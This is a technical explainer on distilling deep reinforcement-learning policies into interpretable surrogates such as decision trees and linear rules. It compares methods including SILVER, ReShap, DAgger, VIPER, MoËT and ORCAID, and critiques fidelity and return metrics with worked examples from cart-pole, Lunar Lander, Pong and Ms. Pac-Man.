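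A policy has no defined output when some of its inputs are missing, so v needs a careful definition. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) concludes that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning were incorrect or incomplete. Exact values are also hard to compute, because they require v for every subset of inputs in every state. Sixteen inputs have 65,536 subsets, and 28,224 pixels have far too many to evaluate. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) describes this computation as an obstacle to using such explanations and proposes a faster approximation.

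Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, used Shapley values to build a surrogate, in a method later called SILVER. For cart-pole, they collected states from 100 episodes and computed the Shapley values of the four inputs in each state. They sorted these lists of four values into two clusters, one for each action. Next they looked for points about equally far from both cluster centres, where they took the policy to be undecided, and traced these back to the original states. A linear formula fitted to those states gave the border between the two actions. For one of the three networks, the border lies where

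−0.5 × position − 0.687 × velocity − 1.09 × angle − angular velocity − 0.018 = 0

A reader can understand this formula because its four inputs already had names. Li and colleagues tested the method only on cart-pole and MountainCar.

Ms. Pac-Man has no such list of inputs and has nine actions. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compressed the frames to 16 learned numbers and looked for one borderline state for each of the 36 pairs of actions. With nine clusters, a borderline state can be close to several of them, so distance no longer shows which action it belongs to. They therefore ran the policy on each state and recorded the action it chose.

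ReShap, the later method by Qian and colleagues, drops the borderline states. It runs the policy for 1,000 episodes and records the 16 features and the chosen action at every step. It then fits a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression (which computes a weighted sum for each action and turns the sums into probabilities) to all the recorded pairs. ReShap still computes Shapley values, but only to describe which features the policy depends on, not to fit the surrogates.

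### Sixteen numbers without names

Qian and colleagues trace one decision in Ms. Pac-Man and one in Lunar Lander, both by policies trained with the same algorithm, PPO:

| | Ms. Pac-Man | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| First test | F13 is 6.81, above 0.81 | vertical velocity is −0.580, below −0.05 |
| Second test | F7 is 0.00, below 1.97 | angular velocity is −0.050, below 0.02 |
| Third test | F11 is 11.71, below 20.08 | vertical velocity is −0.580, below −0.1 |
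| Action | 7 | fire the main engine |

The Lunar Lander path is easy to understand. The craft is falling and isn't turning much, so the policy fires the engine that slows the fall. The first test is redundant, since any velocity below −0.1 is also below −0.05. A reader can also question the rule, because none of the three tests uses the craft's height, and in this example the craft is near the top of the screen, where braking seems early. Qian and colleagues cut the printed trees to three levels, so the full tree may well test height further down. Because the inputs are named, the reader at least knows what to look for.

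In the standard numbering of Ms. Pac-Man's actions, action 7 pushes the joystick down and to the right. The policy chose this action in 99.7% of the 76,141 recorded states where F13 was above 0.81, F7 was at most 1.97 and F11 was at most 20.08. But the reader can't tell from these conditions whether Ms. Pac-Man was chasing a pellet, running from a ghost or following a corridor.

A reader also can't use the path to predict the policy's action from a picture of the game, because getting F13, F7 and F11 requires running the frames through the compressing network. The standard version of that network, with 16 outputs, has about 128,000 parameters. Only the last step, from 16 numbers to an action, is simple enough to do by hand. A reader can completely understand one Ms. Pac-Man policy in the same study, trained with A2C, because it always chose action 8 and its tree is therefore a single leaf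 with no features.

The labels don't even carry over from one network to another. In the 2025 paper by Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, a tree for a PPO policy in the same game also reaches action 7 after three tests, but the tests are on features 12, 4 and 2, with thresholds of about 14,173, 2,305 and 6,695. The two paths have no feature in common, and their thresholds differ by a factor of hundreds or more. Readers can't tell from the printed trees whether the two paths describe the same behaviour.

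The 16 learned features appear to be the output of the policy's own image-processing layers. If so, they contain everything the rest of the network uses, and a surrogate could in principle reach 100% fidelity. A list of named objects may omit something the policy depends on, which could lower that limit. But a researcher can read a tree that uses named objects and notice that a wall or the opponent's paddle is missing. With the 16 features, the researcher can't tell from the surrogate what in the image the policy depends on.

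### Attempts to name learned features

Qian and colleagues had a language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, put the tree's decisions into words. They instructed it to translate the numbers into a reason that made sense in the game. For the Ms. Pac-Man path, the explanation only repeated the tree's tests, stating that F13 was above its threshold and the other two features were below theirs. The model had little other information to use, since the prompt included the feature values and the tree but not what the features respond to.

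A more fluent answer might have been worse, because a language model trained on text about Ms. Pac-Man could easily generate a plausible story about ghosts for any three numbers. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues raise this concern about an earlier method in which a language model explained a policy's equations. They suspect that such explanations come from the model's prior knowledge of the task.

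Qian and colleagues list the features' lack of meaning as a limitation of ReShap, and plan to use models trained on both images and text to produce meaningful features. Coppens and colleagues suggest keeping two linked descriptions of each state, one in the policy's own features and one in terms people understand. Either way, a name for a learned feature is a hypothesis. If F13 is supposed to measure the distance to the nearest ghost, a researcher can move the ghost and see whether F13 changes as expected. Atrey and colleagues did something similar when they moved the tunnel in Breakout to test what a saliency map seemed to show.

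*ConceptTree* (2026), a method for robots that handle objects, gives the features meanings before fitting the tree. A network learns to turn what the robot observes into a list of concepts, each with an intended meaning, and a decision tree chooses the robot's next skill by comparing one concept at a time with a threshold. When the robot makes a bad choice, a person can follow the path to the concept that caused it and correct the error without retraining the network. However, the tree is only as accurate as the network that scores the concepts. If the original decisions depended on something in the image that isn't on the list, the tree will miss it, just as a Pong tree would miss the opponent's paddle if its inputs didn't include it.

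## How is a surrogate fitted to a policy?

Once a researcher has chosen the surrogate's inputs, fitting it looks like ordinary supervised learning, with observations as the inputs and the original policy's actions as the correct answers. The difficulty is choosing which observations to include. When a surrogate controls the agent, its actions affect what it observes next, so a small error can lead it into situations its training data never covered.

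### The basic procedure

Farooq and Iqbal used a simple version of the procedure for their search drones. They recorded 100,000 pairs from 1,000 episodes, each pair consisting of 50 features and the action the policy chose. They then fitted one depth-limited decision tree per drone and measured fidelity on 20,000 held-out pairs. Raising the maximum depth from 15 to 20 more than doubled the size of each tree, to about 4,200 nodes.

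They fitted the trees with CART (classification and regression trees), a method from 1984 that most work in this field still uses. CART builds a tree from the top down, looking for tests that separate the actions. It scores a group of observations by its Gini impurity:

impurity = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

Here pₖ is the share of the group in which the policy takes action k. If a cart-pole policy pushes left in 50 of 100 observations and right in the other 50, the impurity is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. The test "is the pole turning left?" might split them into one group with 45 left pushes and 5 right pushes, and another with 5 left and 45 right. Each group has an impurity of 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. CART tries every feature and threshold, keeps the test that gives the lowest average impurity, and repeats the search inside each group until the groups are pure or the tree reaches its size limit.

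CART never revises an earlier test, so a better tree of the same size may exist. For continuous actions, such as a torque, CART minimises the squared error instead, and each leaf holds the average action of its observations.

### Behaviour cloning and its errors

*Behaviour cloning* means fitting the surrogate only to states that the original policy visits. Qian and colleagues do this in ReShap, and argue that it keeps the surrogate close to what the agent really does. The trouble starts when the surrogate has to act on its own. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on how much worse than the original it can then do:

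J(g) ≤ J(π) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of an episode, where each step costs between 0 and 1. T is the number of steps, and ε is the probability that the surrogate g and the original policy π choose different actions in a state that π visits. The surrogate makes about Tε errors per episode, and each error can raise the cost of up to T remaining steps, which gives the T²ε term.

In cart-pole, with 500 steps and a fidelity of 99.9%, the bound T²ε is 250, or half the episode. If a single wrong push always ended the episode, the surrogate would average a return of about 393 instead of 500. The loss in real cart-pole is smaller, because the next push can usually correct a wrong one. But in some tasks the loss does grow with T², so improving the bound requires further assumptions.

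More data of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer a kart in a racing game by copying a human player. Extra laps by the human didn't reduce how often the kart fell off the track, because the laps were all very similar and seldom included recoveries from mistakes. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The controller that copied it often got stuck against obstacles because its data contained no examples of getting out of that position.

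### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Run the original policy, record the states it visits and its actions, and fit a first surrogate.
2. Run the surrogate and record the states that it visits.
3. Look up the original's action in each of those states and add the new pairs to the data.
4. Fit a new surrogate to all the data so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the surrogate that does best in validation.

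The surrogate's actions determine which states the agent visits, but the training labels are always the expert's actions. If the surrogate gets Mario stuck against a pipe, the next round of data contains many states next to that pipe, each labeled with the expert's action for getting past it.

With about 1,000 new data points per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds, and never after fifteen. Mario travelled 2,980 units on average, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The average rose slightly, to 3,030, when the expert took over some of the steps during data collection, possibly because Mario then spent less time stuck in one place.

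DAgger suits policy networks well because a network can label each unfamiliar situation almost instantly, while a human expert would have to work through thousands of them. DAgger requires a simulator or some other place where a bad surrogate can run safely, so recorded data from a hospital or a factory wouldn't be enough.

The corresponding guarantee is J(g) ≤ J(π) + uTε + O(1). Here ε is the error on the states that the surrogates visited during training, O(1) is a term that doesn't grow with T, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to J if the original takes over straight afterwards. If the original can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows with T instead of T². If one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

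Changing the data also has a drawback when the tree is meant as an explanation. A small tree has few leaves, and DAgger may use some of them on states that the original network never reaches. The network's actions in those states may be of little interest, and it may not have been trained on them. The tree needs to be right in those states if it will replace the network, but someone who only wants to know how the network normally behaves could reasonably prefer cloning.

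### VIPER

DAgger treats all disagreements alike, but some matter far more than others. VIPER, the method that Bastani and colleagues applied to Pong, uses the original policy's own estimates of future reward to tell them apart. Q(s, a) is the total reward the original expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its usual policy from then on. V(s) is the same quantity for the action it would really choose. Each state gets the weight

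weight(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

which is the most that a wrong action could cost there. Suppose a cart-pole network expects a further reward of 180 after one push and 179 after the other, because the pole is nearly upright. The weight is 1. In another state the pole is close to the limit, and the two values are 150 and 3, so the weight is 147.

The algorithm repeats the following round N times:

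1. Run the current policy for M episodes. In the first round this is the original network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Label every visited state with the network's action and add the pairs to the data.
3. Draw a new training set from all the data, choosing each pair with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a tree to the new set with CART.

It then returns the best of the N trees. In the cart-pole example, step 3 draws the dangerous state 147 times as often as the harmless one, so the tree CART fits will probably get the dangerous state right even if it has few leaves. Resampling also requires no changes to CART.

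A state's weight depends on the worst action, which a tree may be unlikely to choose. With six actions, a state can get a high weight because of one disastrous action, even if the other four mistakes would be harmless. This can't happen with two actions, because only one mistake is possible.

Some networks output only action probabilities, not Q values. For these, Bastani and colleagues replace Q with the logarithm of the action's probability. The weight is then the difference in log probability between the network's most and least likely actions, which need not match how much the choice of action affects reward.

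Their comparison on Pong used the same network and the same named quantities for both methods. These are the smallest trees, counted in nodes, that reached a given average score:

| Pong score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (level with the opponent) | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (the maximum) | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER took 80 rounds of ten episodes each to produce a tree with a perfect score. A tree with 127 nodes already scored 20, so most of the perfect tree's nodes were needed only to gain the last point. Bastani and colleagues think VIPER's trees are smaller because it prioritizes accuracy in critical states. This is plausible, since the weights are the main difference between the two methods.

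They also fitted a tree to a network that controls the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The tree achieved a return of 4,014, or 96% of the network's 4,189, but with 9,757 nodes it was too large for anyone to read in full.

### What VIPER's guarantee covers

The guarantee comes from adding up the reward lost when the surrogate departs from the original's choice. Each departure lowers the expected total reward by V(s) − Q(s, g(s)). If the original's expected return is 200 at the start and the surrogate makes two departures, with losses of 3 and 10, the surrogate's expected return is 187. Bastani and colleagues prove that the average loss over the states the surrogate visits, multiplied by the number of steps, exactly equals the difference in return. Counting disagreements gives no such equality, and they construct a task in which the surrogate that agrees with the original more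 often earns less reward.

From this they derive the guarantee:

J(g) ≤ J(π) + Tε + Õ(1)

J is now minus the expected return, so lower is better. As before, g is the surrogate, π the original policy and T the number of steps. The training loss ε is the lowest average loss that any single model in the chosen class could achieve on the states that all N surrogates visited. The loss is the error multiplied by its weight, or an upper bound on that product. Õ(1) is a remainder that stays bounded as T grows, apart from logarithmic factors.

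The factor u from DAgger's bound is gone, but ε now includes something like it. If the model class can't get the critical states right, ε is large, and so is the loss the bound permits. The advantage is that mistakes in harmless states are no longer counted as if they were severe.

The theorem holds for at least one of the N surrogates, with probability at least 1 − δ, if N is on the order of L²T² log(1/δ), where L is the largest possible loss in a single state. In cart-pole with 200 steps, L could be close to 200. L²T² would then be about 1.6 billion rounds, before constants and logarithms, compared with the 80 rounds used in the Pong run.

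More basically, the proof is for Q-DAgger, a general version of the method that needs a convex loss. Roughly, this means the fitting problem has no local optima worse than the best solution. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that fitting a tree is not a convex problem, and they call the tree version a heuristic. The evidence that VIPER works for trees is therefore experimental.

### Cloning, DAgger and Q-DAgger compared

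The largest experiment is the one by Kohler and colleagues. They wrote a single program that performs behaviour cloning when it runs for one round, DAgger when it runs for several, and Q-DAgger when it also uses VIPER's weights. They fitted 15 kinds of model with it: a linear rule, ordinary trees of five sizes, trees with slanted tests of five sizes, and small neural networks of four sizes. Not every method ran on every group of tasks:

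| Tasks | Cloning | DAgger | Q-DAgger | Surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control (8) | yes | yes | yes | about 35,000 |
| Simulated robots (4) | yes | yes | no | about 5,000 |
| Atari with named objects (4) | no | yes | yes | about 400 |

DAgger beat cloning in both groups of tasks where the two were compared. Q-DAgger did better than DAgger on Atari, though that result comes from only five repetitions per game. The surrogates almost always matched the original networks' returns on the simple control tasks, but on robots and Atari games even the best method fell short on average.

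This is good evidence that DAgger produces surrogates that perform better when run on their own. It is weaker evidence of which method describes a network better, because the comparison measured returns, not fidelity.

Cloning can be good enough when the strategy is simple. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared VIPER-style trees with cloned trees, all with a maximum depth of six, in multi-agent games. In one game, an adversary tries to find out which of two targets is real, and the cloned adversary did about as well as the VIPER-style ones. For predators chasing faster prey, the VIPER-style trees were clearly better at depths of four and six.

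Fitting a separate tree to each agent can also miss how a team works together. In the game with two targets, two defenders must each cover a different one. When Milani and colleagues fitted the trees separately, both defenders' trees mostly tested features of the same target. Their joint method grows the trees together, one level at a time, and drops training examples on which too many of the agents' trees would probably be wrong. With this method, each defender concentrated on a different target, and the pair defended better.

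### What each kind of model expresses cheaply

Every model class can express some rules compactly and others only at length. Choosing a class that suits the policy can therefore reduce the surrogate's node count more than improving the fitting method.

| Model class | Short for | Long or difficult for |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | thresholds and exceptions | comparisons between features, gradual changes |
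| Linear rule | one trade-off that holds everywhere | exceptions |
| Tree with linear leaves | gradual control that differs by region | policies with many regions or many inputs |
| Mixture of trees | a slanted border with simple rules on each side | many overlapping regions |
| Program | repeated steps, such as finding the nearest object | fitting it at all |

The staircase problem from Pong, where a tree has to compare two heights, gets worse as the number of possible values grows. Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) measured this in *MoËT* on square grids where the best policy is to go left below the diagonal and right above it. VIPER's tree needed nine nodes on a 5 × 5 grid and 21 on a 10 × 10 grid. A tree with a single test on a weighted sum of the two coordinates needed three nodes on either grid.

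A tree also needs many leaves to approximate a gradual change. If a torque rises steadily from −1 to 1 as an angle grows, a linear rule describes it with one weight and one constant, but a tree with a fixed torque in each leaf needs 20 leaves to stay within 0.05 of it. This is probably part of why the half-cheetah tree is so big. A linear rule can't represent "push towards the lean, unless the cart is near the end of the track", but a tree can with one extra test.

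A mixture of trees is meant to combine both advantages. MoËT has several trees and a gate, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each tree. In the version that is easier to read, the tree with the largest sum makes the decision alone. In the other, all the trees vote, and the sums determine how much each vote counts. Training alternates between fitting each tree to the observations it is currently responsible for and adjusting the gate.

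On cart-pole, the best mixtures had two trees with no tests in them at all, so the whole surrogate was one linear rule:

push right if 2.18 × position + 7.22 × velocity + 20.64 × angle + 25.33 × angular velocity > −1; otherwise push left

On cart-pole, the mixture agreed with the network more than 99% of the time, compared with 97% for a VIPER tree of depth six, and both got the full return of 200. On Lunar Lander, the best mixture reached a return of over 260 and the best VIPER tree about 215. Milani and colleagues judged the difference in performance too small to justify the more complicated structure. That seems wrong for cart-pole, because the mixture is the simpler of the two. It is a fair objection to larger mixtures, where a reader has to understand the gate as well as several trees.

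Programs can contain all of these and also loops. A short loop can express "go to the nearest target", but a tree without a ready-made distance feature would have to compare the targets one pair at a time. However, programs are much harder to search through. Kohler and colleagues chose trees, linear rules and small networks because efficient methods exist for fitting them to examples. Bastani and colleagues noted in 2018 that the programs other researchers had synthesised by imitation did worse than neural networks even on cart-pole.

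No class of surrogate is best for every task. In experiments by Kohler and colleagues, small neural networks tended to get the best returns on classic control tasks, while trees tended to do best on Atari games. On Seaquest, which has 180 inputs, no surrogate reached the score that counted as solving the game.

### Fitting methods from 2026

Several recent methods combine regions with linear rules, mainly for policies with continuous actions. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) builds trees in which each test compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold and each leaf holds a linear formula for every action. To choose a test, the program tries many at random, fits linear formulas on both sides of each split, and keeps the test with the lowest squared error. If the error is still too high, it searches for a better one among similar tests. Afterwards it deletes features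 that hardly affect the result and merges similar neighbouring regions.

ORCAID also changes the data. Inside a DAgger loop, it clusters the visited states so that places where the agent spends a lot of time don't dominate, adds random noise to the cluster centres, and looks up the policy's action at each new point. With features scaled from 0 to 1, a noise level of 0.15 was enough. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues consider this small, but it could still create states that never occur. On nine control tasks, ORCAID's rules matched the original policies more closely than earlier methods did, and with smaller models.

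*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) divides states into regions, each with a centre and a linear rule. A state belongs to the region with the nearest centre. The method starts with one region and fits its rule to 100 recorded episodes. It then uses the original policy's critic, the network that estimates Q, to find states where the rule's action has a low value. It clusters those states, places new centres there, and fits the rules again.

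One surrogate for the continuous version of MountainCar had only three regions. The rule for the region around the valley floor is

force = −1.846 × position + 39.945 × velocity − 1.567

For a car standing still at −0.5, this gives a force of −0.64, which pushes the car left. If the car is moving right at 0.03, the force is 0.55, which pushes it right. In the region nearest the goal, the force is always 1.

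Deproost and colleagues compared their method with one that places new centres at random, over 20 runs per task:

| Task | Original return | Critic: return | Critic: regions | Random: return | Random: regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| MountainCar | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

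Placing regions with the critic requires far fewer regions than random placement to reach about the same return. Random placement might also have worked with fewer, since the comparison didn't hold the number of regions fixed. For BipedalWalker, the surrogate loses more than a quarter of the return and is still very hard to read. Each rule has 24 weights and a constant per motor, so with four motors, 117 rules contain about 11,700 numbers.

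The method also picks out problem states more crudely than VIPER's weighting does. It ranks states by the value of the surrogate's action, not by how much worse that action is than the original policy's. A state where every action has a low value can therefore get a new region even if the existing rule copies the original policy perfectly.

A researcher who understands the task can sometimes add a feature that removes the need to find a slanted border. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) fitted a tree to a policy for a version of cart-pole in which the force can vary. They gave the tree an extra feature, the pole's angle plus a constant times its angular velocity, which roughly predicts where the pole is heading. They also added noise to the network's actions while recording, instead of using DAgger, so that the data would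 show the network recovering from bad positions.

Their tree, with a maximum depth of seven, balanced the pole for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes. The network had pushed smoothly, but the tree rapidly switched the force back and forth, which could wear out a real machine. Al-Tamari and Kadour don't report results without the extra feature or without the noise, so it is unknown how much each contributed. One of their figures must be wrong, because they report the pole swinging between about −0.5 and 0.5 radians, but the episode ends at 0.21.

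Ringer and Tokic instead started with oversized trees of up to 1,024 leaves and compared three ways of cutting them back. The first limits the tree's depth, and the second stops splitting groups in which nearly all the actions are the same. The third removes the least visited nodes, runs the smaller tree, and restores them if the return has fallen too far. This last method did best on most tasks.

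For the continuous version of Lunar Lander, the full tree had a return of 236.5, against 262 for the network. The return fell to 154.6 at 120 leaves but was 206.4 at 32 leaves. Returns varied between episodes by around 90 to 160 points either side of the average, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. On harder tasks, the tree's return was well below the network's even before pruning. With the 1,024-leaf limit, the half-cheetah tree had a return of 5,023, against 8,898 for its network.

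Pruning a tree by return can make it a worse explanation of the network. It removes any branch whose loss doesn't lower the return, even if that branch correctly describes something the network does. Rarely visited branches are the first candidates for removal, and these may describe the network's behaviour in unusual situations. To keep the tree a good description, a researcher would also have to check each cut against the network's actions.

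## How can one tell whether a surrogate matches the policy?

Researchers usually report a surrogate's fidelity, and often its return as well. Either number can be high even when the surrogate describes the original policy badly. To interpret them, a reader needs to know what a trivial surrogate would have scored, which states the test included, and how much the surrogate's mistakes mattered.

### Agreement and the most common action

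Two of the policies that Qian and colleagues tried to explain with ReShap never varied their actions. The A2C policy for Ms. Pac-Man always chose action 8, and the policy for the Atari game Road Runner chose action 4 in all 278,159 recorded states. A one-leaf tree matches each policy perfectly, but this 100% fidelity is no evidence that the method can imitate a policy whose actions vary. Qian and colleagues treat these results as uninformative.

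Less extreme cases are common. *Behavior Cloning in OpenAI using Case Based Reasoning* (2020) notes that all but the most trivial games may require an agent to use some actions far more often than others. Fidelity therefore needs a baseline, namely the agreement a surrogate would get by always choosing the original's most common action. A simple way to correct for it is

skill = (fidelity − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

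which is 0 for the constant surrogate and 1 for a perfect one. Suppose fidelity is 92%. If the original uses two actions equally often, the baseline is 50% and the skill is 0.84. If it takes one action 90% of the time, the skill is only 0.2.

Overall agreement can also be high when the surrogate never takes one of the policy's actions. If a lander's policy fires one side engine in 2% of states and the surrogate never fires it, fidelity can still be 98%. Reporting agreement separately for each of the policy's actions would reveal this.

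A power-grid study shows how much a missing baseline can matter. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) fitted a tree with 100 leaves to a policy that relieves overloaded lines by reconnecting parts of a simulated grid. The tree chose the policy's preferred action, out of 219 possible actions, in 78.3% of test states. However, one leaf, which always predicts action 147, covers 89.6% of the samples. If the test states are spread over the leaves in the same proportions, the other leaves account for at most 10.4 percentage points of the agreement. A surrogate that always chose action 147 would then agree with the policy in at least 67.9% of test states, and the tree's skill would be at most about 0.32.

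### Near misses and distances

Dmitruka and Freivalds also report *top-k agreement*, which counts a match whenever the surrogate's action is among the k actions the original rates highest. For their tree, top-3 agreement was 99.9%. This measure is useful when the original has several almost equally good actions and the surrogate picks a different one of them. But the original's third choice may be one it would hardly ever take, for example if its probabilities are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. The measure is also of little use when there are few actions. In cart-pole, top-2 agreement is always 100%, and in Lunar Lander, top-3 agreement rules out only one of the four actions.

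For policies that output probabilities, researchers can compare the probabilities directly. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), a paper on classifiers, uses the average squared difference. Suppose the original policy pushes right with probability 0.51. A surrogate that gives 0.49 makes a different action more likely, but the squared difference is only 0.0004. A surrogate that gives 0.99 makes the same action more likely, with a squared difference of 0.23. The first surrogate is a much better description if the original samples its actions from these probabilities, but it gets this state wrong if the original always takes the more likely action.

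Researchers who report fidelity should say whether they compared the surrogate's action with the policy's most likely action or with an action sampled from its distribution. When a policy pushes left with probability 0.9, no surrogate can match more than 90% of its sampled actions on average, even if it models the policy perfectly.

One can also compute how probable the original's recorded behaviour is according to the surrogate. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (2024) does this for *policy graphs* in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup together. A policy graph groups states that share a description, such as "holding an onion, pot empty", and records how often the original took each action in each group and which group came next. The graphs with the fewest descriptive terms gave the recorded behaviour the highest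 probability. The paper attributes this to their simpler picture of the game, since the next group is easier to predict when there are fewer groups. Such scores are therefore a poor way to compare surrogates that use different features.

For continuous actions, the usual measure is the mean squared error between the surrogate's actions and the policy's. It depends on the units of the actions, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues scale it by the range of the actions before comparing tasks. Another measure, R², is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the policy's actions. A surrogate that always outputs the average action has an R² of 0, which serves as a baseline.

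The average also hides the pattern of errors. If the original applies no force, a surrogate that always applies 0.1 and one that alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 both have a mean squared error of 0.01, but the first pushes steadily to one side while the second shakes. Al-Tamari and Kadour's force-switching tree resembles the second case, although its forces followed the network's closely on the same recorded states. They therefore propose measuring how often the force changes sign, too.

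Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found that a surrogate with a lower error does not always earn a higher return. They suggest that small deviations add up until the surrogate follows a different course from the policy. They think this is a particular problem for the double pendulum, where small differences in force have a large effect on stability.

### Agreeing on 29 of 30 steps and earning nothing

In the task that Bastani and colleagues constructed to separate agreement from reward, an agent stands on a row of positions and has T steps. The rewards are T in one place and T − α in another. With T = 30 and α = 0.5, the row runs from −9 to 9:

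```
end ← −9 – −8 – −7 – … – 0 – … – 7 – 8 – 9 → end
           ↓           start            29.5
           30
```

The agent can collect only one of the rewards, because collecting either one ends the episode. The episode also ends if the agent walks off the left end or tries a move that isn't available. The original policy walks left to −8, steps down and collects 30. One surrogate always goes left, and the other always goes right.

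| Surrogate | Agreement with the original | Return | Average reward lost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 29 of 30 steps | 0 | 1 |
| Always right | 1 of 30 steps | 29.5 | 0.017 |

These counts come from the paper's proof. Both walks actually end after ten steps, so the agreement is 9 of 10 and 1 of 10, but the order is the same.

The left-going surrogate makes a single mistake, at −8, where it walks past the only way down and loses the entire reward of 30. The right-going surrogate makes nine mistakes, at positions 0 to 8. The first eight don't reduce the reward, because the original policy could still turn round and reach the reward of 30 in time. The ninth, the step from 8 to 9, reduces the reward from 30 to 29.5.

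Agreement can take this into account by weighting each mistake by the value it loses, V(s) − Q(s, g(s)). The total is then 30 for the left-going surrogate and 0.5 for the right-going one. The weight has to use the action the surrogate takes. VIPER's training weight uses the worst possible action, which doesn't help in this task. Trying to step down anywhere except at −8 ends the episode with no reward, so the worst action loses 30 at every position from −8 to 8. With that weight, the right-going surrogate's nine mistakes count 30 each, and the left-going one looks better again.

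Bastani and colleagues call the right-going surrogate the better policy. It is clearly the better replacement for the original, but it is a terrible explanation of it. The original makes nine moves to reach the reward, eight to the left and one down, so someone who believed "always go right" would predict all nine wrongly. "Always go left" predicts eight of them correctly and misses only the move down, which matters most.

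Weighted agreement doesn't show which surrogate is the better explanation. Along the surrogate's own route, the losses in reward at each step add up exactly to the difference in return, so their total contains no more information than the two returns do. The individual losses are still useful because they show where the surrogate lost reward. In practice, calculating them relies on the original policy's estimates of future reward, which may be wrong.

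### Return as a share of the original's

Qian and colleagues found the same split between agreement and return in Lunar Lander. For a policy trained with DQN, their decision tree agreed with the original on 78.0% of states and logistic regression on 73.0%. The returns came out the other way round:

| Original policy | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |
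| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |

*(return as a percentage of the original policy's return)*

Logistic regression earned nearly twice as much reward as the DQN policy it was supposed to describe. This makes it more useful for landing a spacecraft, but a surrogate that lands much better than the original has left out whatever makes the original land badly, and that may be what the reader wants to find out. An engineer who studied the logistic regression to see why the DQN agent does poorly could easily conclude that nothing is wrong with the agent.

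Qian and colleagues respond to these results by making return the primary measure and fidelity the secondary one. That makes sense if the surrogate will replace the policy. If it is meant to explain the policy, fidelity should come first, and a return far above the policy's should count against the surrogate, just as one far below it does. The tree isn't a good description of the policy either, since the two disagree on more than a fifth of states.

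Surrogates that outperform the original policy are not rare. In the Lunar Lander experiment by Vasic and colleagues, the best VIPER tree and the best mixture of trees both earned higher returns than the original network, whose return was 190.9. The power-grid tree also outperformed its teacher.

Expressing the surrogate's return as a percentage of the original's can mislead when returns are negative or close to zero. If the original's return is −100 and the surrogate's is −200, the surrogate scores 200% despite doing worse. When the original's return is close to zero, even a modest difference becomes a huge percentage, which may partly explain the −1,471.0%. Raw returns avoid both problems.

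Two policies can perform equally well but behave differently. In an earlier cart-pole experiment that the Overcooked paper describes, the original policy kept the pole up for all 200 steps in 78.65% of episodes, and a policy graph fitted to it did so in 78.16%. But their average cart movements had a correlation of only 0.26. A hybrid that followed the graph half of the time had a correlation of 0.60 with the original. The graph was also more likely than the original to fail early, around steps 25 to 50. On easy tasks, all the candidates reach the maximum return, so return can't be used to distinguish them.

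The mismatch also occurs in ordinary prediction tasks. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports linear surrogates that closely matched a network's outputs but predicted the data worse than the network did, and in some cases worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. A surrogate may miss only a small part of the network's behaviour, but the network's accuracy can depend on that part.

Researchers often fit many surrogates and keep the one with the best return, which favours lucky runs. Vasic and colleagues trained up to 70 trees for each depth on some tasks, then ran their selected models again to check for this. Most of the best models stayed among the best.

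### Whose states to test on

Kohler and colleagues note that behaviour cloning and DAgger differ in which agent's states they train the surrogate on. Testing the surrogate involves the same choice, which can completely change the result.

Suppose a surrogate for a Mario-like game copies the original policy perfectly except next to a pipe, where it fails to jump. The original spends 10 of its 1,000 steps next to pipes, so the surrogate's fidelity on the original's states is 99%. When the surrogate plays, it gets stuck at the first pipe after 100 steps and stays there for the other 900, so its fidelity on its own states is 10%. The first figure measures how well the surrogate describes the original's normal behaviour, and the second measures how well it still copies the original after its own mistakes.

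If a surrogate is meant to explain a policy, it makes sense to compare the two first on the states the original policy visits, because those are where it makes its decisions. The states the surrogate visits also matter if someone will run it or use it to predict whole episodes. Neither set includes situations that both policies avoid.

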